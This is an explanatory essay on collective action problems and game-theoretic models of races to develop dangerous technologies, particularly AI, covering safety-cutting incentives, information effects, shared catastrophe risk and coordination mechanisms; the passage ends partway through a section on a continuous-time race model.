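# Why states and firms fail to coordinate on dangerous technologies, and when agreements hold

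## What a collective action problem is

A collective action problem arises when each party does best by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. Economists and political scientists use the idea to explain overfished seas, unpaid union dues and arms races. It also applies to dangerous technologies. States or firms may all prefer that a technology arrive slowly or never, yet each may press ahead because it cannot count on the others to wait.

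The United States faced a choice of this sort in late 1949, when scientists and officials in Washington argued over whether to start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the American margin of safety was wide enough that a Soviet lead would not endanger the country. Advocates replied that if the Russians built the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) uses the dispute to show how much a country's decision depends on what it expects to suffer if it holds back alone. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, and by the end of 1955 both countries had tested a hydrogen bomb.

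### Three games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, represents such situations in tables. In the tables below, two rivals, A and B, each either hold back or press ahead. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher numbers are better. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own.

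The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B holds back | B presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A presses ahead** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by pressing ahead and 3 by holding back. If B presses ahead, A gets 1 by pressing ahead and 0 by holding back. A does better by pressing ahead in either case, and the same is true for B, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to press ahead and get 1 each. Knowing that they would each get 3 if both held back doesn't change either side's best choice, and neither does a promise to hold back. A penalty of more than 2 for pressing ahead would make holding back the better choice whatever the other side does, provided somebody can enforce it.

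Officials sometimes write out this reasoning themselves. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a lot of money for no gain. Its author recommended building, and never listed the option a negotiator would have started with, that neither side would build.

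Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can have more reason to hold back if they play it repeatedly. Suppose each holds back until the other presses ahead, then presses ahead in every later round. Let δ be the weight each puts on the next round compared with the present one. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Pressing ahead now is worth 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Holding back is at least as good when δ is one half or more. This only works if each side quickly notices what the other has done and if there is a next round, which there might not be if a technology gave its first owner a decisive lead.

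In the assurance game, or stag hunt, the two highest payoffs change places:

| | B holds back | B presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A presses ahead** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The older name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but who lose it if one of them runs after a rabbit. Joint restraint is now both parties' first choice and is a Nash equilibrium. Both pressing ahead is also an equilibrium, because a party that expects the other to press ahead gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by holding back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 5*p* to A and pressing ahead is worth 1 + 2*p*, so A should hold back whenever *p* is above one third. This tipping point is itself an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

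That threshold rises as the outcome of waiting alone gets worse. If A's payoff for waiting alone is −7 instead of 0, A needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that B will wait. On one reading of the hydrogen bomb quarrel, two Americans could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about the programme, because only one of them thought the country could survive coming second. The remedy here is reassurance. Jervis recommends inspection and breaking one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct at every step and loses little if the other cheats. Voicing suspicion does harm, because a party that learns it is distrusted has more reason to expect the other side to defect, and so to defect itself.

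Chicken starts from the prisoner's dilemma and swaps the two lowest payoffs, so that the worst outcome for each is that both press ahead:

| | B holds back | B presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A presses ahead** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

A party that is sure the other will press ahead now does better to yield. In two of the three Nash equilibria, one party presses ahead and the other yields, and each prefers the one where it presses ahead. In the third, each party chooses at random and yields one time in three, so both press ahead four times in nine. The parties have to bargain over who yields and what that party gets in return. Each is tempted to commit publicly to pressing ahead, or to seem a little irrational, so that the other yields. Persuading everyone that an all-out contest would be ruinous therefore doesn't guarantee restraint, and it may give leverage to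 whichever party seems more willing to risk one.

Much of the disagreement about technology races is about which game the parties are playing. Inspection can resolve an assurance game, but inspection alone won't stop rivals who would press ahead even if they were certain the other had stopped. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, on the conditions that each developer gains more by pressing ahead whatever the rest do, and that all would gain from common restraint. Dasdan proves that under these conditions universal defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. The proof is valid, but it is an open question whether the actual payoffs meet these conditions. A developer who would gladly stop if the others stopped does not meet the first.

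### Public goods and the size of groups

With more than two parties, the shared benefit is usually a public good. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson defined this as a good that cannot feasibly be withheld from others in a group once anyone in the group consumes it. Lower risk of a worldwide accident is a public good because a country that continues hazardous research is as safe from other countries' laboratories as one that has closed its own. The country that continues is free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint or effort without contributing. Its research also creates an externality, a harm or risk imposed on others.

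People with a common interest do not always act on it, though many social scientists before Olson assumed they would. Olson's counterexample was a competitive industry. All the firms want a higher price, which requires producing less, but a firm that cuts its output alone sells less at almost the same price. So each firm expands, and the price falls. A single firm also has no reason to pay for a lobbyist who might win a tariff for the whole industry. The problem remains even when people feel strong loyalty to the group. Olson pointed out that the state cannot fund itself through voluntary contributions, even with patriotism and law on its side.

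Small groups can do better because one member may gain enough to pay for some of the good alone. This happens when the member's share of the group's benefit is larger than the ratio of the total cost to the total benefit. If a good costs 100 and is worth 1,000 to the group, a member who receives a fifth of the benefit gains 200 and will buy it alone if necessary. If the benefit is split equally among fifty members, each gains only 20 and nobody buys it. Even a member who pays will buy too little, because it stops when another unit would cost more than the member itself would gain, ignoring the benefit to the others. The smaller members add nothing, because they already have more than they would have bought. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it might explain why large countries carry so much of the cost of NATO. He thought large groups could solve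 the problem through coercion or a separate reward that goes only to those who contribute.

The sociologist Pamela Oliver objected that large groups often do act, and that we should expect them to, since they have more resources and more potential contributors. Her objection is stronger against the slogan that large groups fail than against the inequality. Adding members shrinks the average share, but it can also bring in someone with an unusually large stake, and by Olson's own reasoning one such member may be enough to provide some of the good.

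### The commons, and people who managed it

The best-known example of a collective action problem comes from the biologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*, in which herders share a pasture. Suppose an extra animal brings its owner 10 units of benefit and does 30 units of damage to the grass, spread equally over ten herders. The owner bears 3 units of the damage and comes out 7 ahead. But when all ten add an animal, each gains 10 and loses 30. Hardin concluded that freedom in a commons ruins everyone, and that the remedy was coercion that people agree to impose on one another. Writers on AI often call such situations "multipolar traps", a newer term that spread through Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. The essay describes competitions in which anyone can get ahead by sacrificing some other value, until everyone has sacrificed it.

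The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied commons that had survived, some of them for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule written down in 1517 forbade citizens to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who broke the rule and kept half the money. Cheating was hard to hide because the herdsmen already had to count the cows to divide the cheese.

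Ostrom's strongest numerical evidence comes from Castellón in eastern Spain, where farmers took turns drawing water from shared canals and a stolen turn might save a whole crop in a dry year. Two books of fines survive, from 1443 and 1486. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to steal water. The roughly 200 recorded thefts amount to 0.8% of those 25,000 chances. The guards must have missed some, but even at four times that rate, farmers passed up about 97% of their chances to steal, although the usual fine was a few pennies.

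Fines that small cannot have frightened a farmer whose field was dying. Ostrom argues that farmers also learned from the patrols that their neighbours were keeping the rules, and people who believe this are willing to keep them too. Enforcement also took little effort. In the rotation systems, the farmer next in line stood at the canal waiting for water and would easily notice if the one before him ran over time.

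From these cases and others in Japan and the Philippines she drew eight features that long-lived institutions shared:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. Rules on use suit local conditions and match what each user must put in.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start low and rise with the seriousness of the offence.
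6. Users have quick, cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. Governments leave users free to organise.
8. Larger systems work in layers, with small units inside bigger ones.

Ostrom called the list speculative and declined to say that every item was necessary. She had picked these cases because they lasted, and that by itself cannot show why they did. However, the Ostrom Workshop, the research centre she co-founded, reports in *Ostrom Design Principles* that the features are usually missing where commons have failed. The users also had advantages that rival powers seldom have. They lived side by side for generations, expected their grandchildren to farm the same land, and did not differ greatly in wealth or skill.

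### How individual efforts add up

The damage to Hardin's pasture depends on the total number of animals, and many other shared problems also depend on a total. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had almost always assumed that individual contributions simply add up, although other rules matter in practice.

The harm from orbital debris depends on the total amount. Each satellite operator either adds to that total or refrains, and every fragment counts about equally. Operators are tempted to free ride, as in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

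Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts. If several laboratories hold the same engineered virus, the most careless one largely determines how safe the public is. Suppose each unit of care reduces a laboratory's payoff by 1, and each unit of the lowest level of care among them adds 2 to every laboratory's payoff. If all the laboratories take the same level of care, none gains by raising or lowering its own level alone. Any common level, high or low, is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which makes this an assurance game. Abstaining from a technology that one developer could release on everybody has the same structure, although a developer that would gain privately from releasing it may have an incentive to do so even if the others abstain.

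A best-shot problem is the reverse, because only the largest contribution counts. Once one team has designed a vaccine that works and shares it, a second and worse design adds little. If the vaccine is worth 10 to each of two countries and costs 6 to develop, each would pay for it if the other wouldn't, but would much rather the other paid. This is close to a game of chicken, and the danger is that each waits for the other.

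A threshold good appears only when contributions reach a certain level. Electricity companies on a shared grid need enough spare capacity between them to cover the sudden loss of a large power station, and if they fall short, the grid may fail for all of them. Suppose five of ten companies must pay 2 each for all ten to receive a benefit of 5 each. A company gains 3 by contributing if exactly four others do. Its contribution is wasted if fewer do and unnecessary if five already do. In equilibrium, either nobody contributes or exactly five do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that subgroups that gain even when they alone pay cannot punish free riders by stopping without hurting themselves.

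### Firms have courts, states do not

States have a further difficulty that herders and power companies mostly escape. Jervis analysed it as the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone, but the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whether or not Britain meant to. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British took it as proof of hostile intent. They were partly right, which makes such cases hard to judge. A government that thinks its own purposes are obviously peaceful will see any countermove as aggression.

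Technology can worsen or ease the dilemma. Jervis argued that cooperation is easier when defence has the advantage over attack, and when others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A country can even benefit from making its rival safer. Around 1960 some American analysts wanted the Soviet Union to protect its missiles against a first strike, because a country whose missiles can survive an attack has less reason to launch them early. But sympathy for a rival's fears can also be risky. In the 1930s British leaders treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances, which Jervis counts among the errors that helped destroy Europe.

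Two firms can hold each other to a bargain by signing a contract and suing if it is broken. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, notes that this works only where the law allows the firms to cooperate. A regulator may see a pact among competitors to delay a product as a cartel restricting output. Barrett also notes that even Ostrom's villagers lived under governments that could have stepped in. States have no such authority above them. They join treaties or stay out as they please, and today's leaders cannot bind their successors. An agreement among states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that every party has its own reasons to join and keep it. In Barrett's model, only a few countries can sustain such an agreement when much is at stake.

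## Models of competitors who cut safety to win

In the games described so far, a party can only hold back or press ahead. Developers of a dangerous technology can usually also choose how much time to spend on precautions as they keep working. Researchers model this as a race to reach the technology first, in which a competitor can move faster by accepting more risk.

### A race between teams

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

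A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The range µ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. When µ is large, one team's lead in capability is usually bigger than what another can gain by dropping its precautions.

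Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A laboratory might know its budget and staff, for example, but not whether its approach will work. All *n* teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the expected gain is ε*es*/µ. But the team's AI is also more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), and if this exceeds 1, the teams take every precaution.

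With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of *s* = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 0.5. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 0.8. Each of the five wins only one time in five, so it loses little by making its own AI more dangerous. In both cases, the teams would be better off if they all took full precautions. With two teams, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.5 instead of the 0.25 it gets in equilibrium. But if one team is fully careful, the other gains by being slightly less careful.

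Suppose instead that each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team in equilibrium sets its safety at half its capability. If the rival does this, its score is half its capability, so a team with capability *x* and safety *s* wins if the rival's capability is below 2(*x* − *s*), which has probability 2(*x* − *s*). The team's expected payoff is 2*s*(*x* − *s*), which is highest at *s* = *x*/2. The more capable team wins, and the higher of two random capabilities averages two thirds. The winner's safety therefore averages one third, and the risk of disaster is 0.67.

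Finally, suppose every team can see the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff would then also be *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it accepted defeat. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to Δ/*e* or 1, whichever is lower. With *e* = 1, the leader's safety equals the gap, which averages one third for two random capabilities, so the risk is again 0.67.

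The formulas give these risks of disaster when µ = 1:

| | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

### Why knowing more raises the risk

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. An uninformed team has an even chance of beating a single rival, so it has a stake in the safety of its own AI. A team that knows it is weak rarely wins, so it rarely suffers from its own carelessness. Weak teams therefore cut safety deeply, which gives strong teams more reason to cut it too. When two teams at full enmity each know only their own capability, their possible scores span half a point, compared with a whole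 point when they are uninformed. Each bit of safety a strong team gives up therefore overtakes twice as many possible rivals. Even the strongest possible team takes no more care than an uninformed one would, and every other team takes less.

When all capabilities are visible, the danger comes from close races, because a leader with a rival just behind it can take almost no precautions without falling behind. A leader that can see it is far ahead can take more, which is why open information is safer than private information at enmity 0.5. If skill matters much more, private information is safer. At µ = 4 and full enmity, two teams face a risk of 0.08 with private information and 0.23 with open information. Under private information, a dangerous winner appears only if both teams are weak, but under open information one can appear whenever the two are closely matched.

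Nobody has measured µ or *e* for a real race, so these numbers illustrate a mechanism rather than forecast an outcome. The safest condition is hard to bring about because developers can't forget what they know about themselves. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs. They see more scope for reducing enmity, for example through joint projects.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models one way to lower enmity. Firms pledge that the winner will give part of the prize to good causes. If they value those causes as highly as their own profit, pledging half the prize lowers enmity from 1 to 0.5, which cuts the risk from 0.67 to 0.42 for two firms that know each other's capabilities. The pledge binds only if every competitor signs, and a winner with enormous new power might not honour it.

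### A race of many rounds, and when rules help

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into many rounds of development. A safe developer pays for precautions in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *v*, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback that wipes out all its earnings. Developers earn some market income every round, and the first to finish takes a large prize. If others find out that a developer is cutting corners in a round, it earns nothing for that round. The model is evolutionary, so developers copy whichever strategies have been earning more instead of calculating an equilibrium. The simulation tracks which behaviour spreads.

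If the finish is near, the prize outweighs everything else. Suppose two safe developers can each expect a share of 1. Two unsafe developers each expect *v*(1 − *p*), where *v* is the factor by which finishing sooner raises the payoff and *p* is the chance of losing everything. An unsafe developer facing a safe one expects the whole prize, 2*v*(1 − *p*), and the safe one gets nothing. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But safe behaviour spreads only if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*v*).

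At a speed of 1.5, the two thresholds for *p* are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, developers would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour takes over, so a rule that enforces safety helps. At *p* = 0.6 the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, because cheating on a safe rival brings 1.2. At *p* = 0.7 cheating brings 0.9 and the race is an assurance game, but unsafe behaviour still spreads because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets nothing. Above 0.78, developers choose safety without a rule. Below 0.33, a safety rule does harm because it slows developers who would all gain from taking a small risk.

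"Harm" here means lower average earnings for the competitors. In the main version of the model, a setback hurts only the developer that caused it, while in a variant the racers share the loss. Neither version counts losses to bystanders, so the argument for leaving a low-risk race alone is much weaker where bystanders would suffer too.

Rules can also do harm when the race is long. Market income then matters more than the prize, and fear of exposure keeps most developers careful, sometimes more careful than is good for them. With Han and colleagues' parameter values, including a 50% chance of exposure and no risk of a setback, caution spreads even though each developer would earn about 1.5 per round if all rushed and only about 1 if all were careful. The researchers conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

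With more competitors, a short race needs rules over a wider range of risks, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who cuts corners. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, reran the race on networks in which a few developers have many connections and most have few. Unsafe behaviour became much rarer, which suggests that a regulator might achieve a lot by influencing a few central firms. These results come from simulated developers that imitate one another, though experimenters have since had people play the race.

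### Luck and laggards

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where the lead is the difference in scores and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 62 per cent of the time when *m* is 5 and 99 per cent when *m* is 50. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because states have less reason to drop precautions for an advantage that luck may cancel.

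Luck also affects whether open or private information is more dangerous. In one set of simulations with high enmity, open information is riskier than private information when *m* is above about 6, and safer when it is below. Two states that can see they are evenly matched have a strong reason to cut safety only when a tiny lead decides the race. A weak state that can't see how strong its rival is keeps cutting safety even when luck matters more. The race becomes more dangerous still if the loser's tests can also cause the disaster, because each state then has less control over the outcome and less reason to be careful.

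Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Honest disclosure might well have calmed that race. But a mistaken estimate drove the race, whereas states in the model know the true odds of facing a strong rival. The Soviet satellite Sputnik serves as the opposite case, in which a public demonstration that the rivals were close set off a race. These few examples were chosen to fit the theory, so they can't test it.

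In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model states that can wait to use a risky technology until they understand it better. In their model, a close race is not always the most dangerous. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use the technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is nearly as capable as the leader gambles on using it early, because it expects to lose if it waits. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

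Safety research can backfire in these models. Suppose neither side will deploy a weapon that has a 30 per cent chance of causing a shared disaster. If research halves the danger, both may decide to deploy, and the risk rises from zero to at least 15 per cent. A larger improvement would still be worth having, and so would a modest one if both sides were going to deploy anyway.

### More firms, more speed

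*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) applies similar reasoning to industry structure. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

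Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part. Suppose the winner gains 10 if there is no catastrophe, every firm loses 100 if there is one, and a rival working alone has a 20 per cent chance of causing one. A firm that stays out expects −20. If it joins, has an even chance of winning and leaves the danger unchanged, it expects −16. So it joins, although it would rather nobody built AGI. If joining raised the chance of catastrophe above about 24 per cent, however, the firm would do better to stay out.

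The effect of giving firms more resources also changes at the critical size. In a market with few firms, extra computing power can leave more room for safety work, so restricting it could reduce safety. If a firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first may cause firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also wait and free ride on what their rivals learn by experimenting.

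### When accidents cost the seller money

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) comes close to the opposite conclusion. In its model, one company supplies a language model to several firms that compete for customers, such as travel agencies with a booking chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. These losses grow with sales, so they act as an extra cost on every booking, and safety training reduces them. An agency with lower costs can win customers from the others, which benefits the agency but not the industry, so agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. In the model, when two firms offer moderately similar services, a given cut in costs is worth a third more to the firm that achieves it than to the industry.

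Adding competitors doesn't necessarily make products safer. More rivals mean smaller profits for each firm, which can reduce what it spends. The supplier of the underlying model may also invest too little, because it can't charge for the full benefit of its work. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks.

In this market the seller of a faulty product bears the loss itself and must keep attracting customers. In a race there is one big prize, precautions take time, and a disaster hurts careful and careless competitors alike. The same company can face both situations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies building frontier AI, the most capable general models,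 to spend considerable sums on preventing many types of accident, but that they neglect research into rare catastrophes. A company might therefore work hard to stop its chatbot insulting customers and do too little about a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

### Acting alone with good intentions

A dangerous technology can also get out when nobody is competing, as Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose ten well-meaning laboratories have each discovered how to make a virus more contagious. Publishing the method would be harmful, but each laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. That leaves a chance of about 65 per cent that at least one publishes,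 and one publication is enough to cause the harm.

To bring the overall chance back down to 10 per cent, each laboratory would have to cut its error rate to about 1 per cent. A vote would work much better. If the laboratories published only when at least six of the ten were in favour, the chance of a mistake would be about 1 in 7,000. Real laboratories read the same journals and tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the 65 per cent chance of a mistake without a vote but also makes the vote less reliable. Requiring a majority can also block a useful discovery.

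Even without a vote, a laboratory can treat the restraint of the other nine as evidence that it has misjudged the danger, just as the winner of an auction should suspect that it bid too much. Sharing information helps these laboratories because they all want the same outcome, but rivals in a close race may respond to it by cutting their precautions.

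## Models of a disaster that would strike every competitor

Recent models differ on whether competitors in a race would slow down once there was a large enough danger of a disaster that would ruin every competitor, including the winner. It seems natural that they would, and fear of retaliation restrains nuclear powers in a similar way. Most of the disagreement comes from what the models assume will happen if one competitor holds back.

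### A danger that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the disaster makes no difference to the decision to go ahead. Two rivals compete to deploy AGI, and whoever does so first pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AI works as intended and is worth *V*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each side *D*, whoever deployed it. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are:

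- deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- coming second: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so subtracting one from the other leaves π*V* − *I*. Each rival deploys as soon as *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large *D* is.

Suppose π is 0.8, *I* is 8 and *D* is 100. The rivals deploy once the prize is worth more than 10, although deploying has a positive expected value only above 35. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 1,000, the top of the range rises from 35 to 260 and the bottom stays at 10. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which rivals knowingly deploy at an expected loss. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a more destructive war does deter a country from attacking, because it can expect peace if it doesn't attack and so compares attacking with a payoff of zero.

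Competitors who trust their own safety work more than their rival's have a further reason to hurry. If one thinks its AI has a 0.8 chance of working and its rival's has only a 0.7 chance, deploying first reduces its expected loss from disaster by 10. That is more than the cost of 8, so it would deploy even if the AI were worth nothing.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one competitor holds back, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI, so the expected loss is (1 − π)*D* either way. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability *q*, and that otherwise nobody does. Deploying first is then worthwhile only if π*V* − *I* exceeds (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*. When *q* is 1, the right-hand side is zero, which is Tan's result. When *q* is 0.9, the prize has to be worth more than 12.5 if *D* is 100, 35 if *D* is 1,000 and 260 if *D* is 10,000. The prospect of a very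 large disaster can therefore deter a competitor even if there is only a one in ten chance that its rival would also wait.

In the model, π rises with the time spent on safety research, so a rival that deployed later would deploy a safer AI. If π had reached 0.9 by then, a competitor would go first only for a prize above 22.5, and that threshold would rise with *D*.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, models a race in which both sides choose beforehand whether to cooperate. Joint restraint becomes a stable equilibrium when the risk from misaligned AGI, meaning AGI with goals its makers did not intend, outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the two sides no longer have this choice once a race is under way, because the rival is then accelerating by default. That may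 be right if the rival is a week from finishing, but it is much less convincing if the rival has years of work ahead and can watch what others do. Tan accepts that a leader could wait if inspection showed that its rival was still far from deploying.

The model also assumes that second place is worth almost nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the losers. With the numbers above and *D* at 100, the suicide region disappears if the loser receives about 42 per cent of the prize, and the share needed approaches half as the disaster gets worse. Tan therefore recommends sharing the prize, along with a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to make a developer as cautious as would be best for the two sides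 combined. Nobody could pay that if *D* were the cost of global ruin, so deposits suit smaller disasters better.

### When holding back makes a difference

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues conclude that fear of disaster can make a moratorium on superintelligence serve each state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Losing control of the AI does harm *C* to everyone. The chance of disaster is 15 per cent if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins, but pausing makes a state less likely to win.

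Between two evenly matched enemies with *W* = 1 and little uncertainty about what the technology requires, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82 per cent of the time. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), compared with 0.5 for pausing too, so each state keeps to a joint pause if *C* is above about 1.6. If the other state is already racing, pausing is the better choice only if *C* is above about 8.9.

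When *C* is below 1.6, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they play an assurance game, Trust, and may both race or both pause, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 8.9 both pause, in Safe Harmony. The remaining outcome, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. If the leader would win nine times in ten on equal terms, it pauses whatever the laggard does once *C* is above about 1. The laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.7, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent.

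*C* doesn't cancel out here because a state that pauses may still win, in which case there is no disaster. Against an equal rival that races, the pausing state wins 18 per cent of the time. If pausing meant giving up any chance of winning, *C* would cancel out against a racing rival, as it does in Tan's model. Even then, a joint pause could hold, because a state that broke it would create a danger that didn't exist before. A shared danger deters a competitor only to the extent that the competitor's own restraint reduces it. Because a pausing state can still win, the "pause" in this model is closer to very careful development than to a ban.

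The assumed 15 per cent risk sets both the danger of racing and the speed that racing gains. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of such disasters. Those surveys asked about AI in general rather than about a race between two states. If the risk were 5 per cent, the two equal enemies would keep to a joint pause only with *C* above about 2.9, instead of 1.6. The threshold would rise to about 6.8 if the speed advantage stayed the same, but in the model a lower risk also means a smaller speed advantage. Doubling the risk to 30 per cent makes a joint pause easier to keep, by lowering the threshold to 0.6, but a state would then pause alone only with *C* above about 21, because a racing rival would be so much faster.

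Other researchers also see the AI race as an assurance game. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. These assumptions might motivate the United States to race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they also make a race extremely dangerous, since it could lead to a war between great powers or to loss of control over the AI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. None of these arguments shows that states will cooperate, because an assurance game can also end in a race.

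### Keeping pace with safety

The models above reduce the race to one decision, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the capability frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

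There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the firms face a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. The hazard stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further ahead, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

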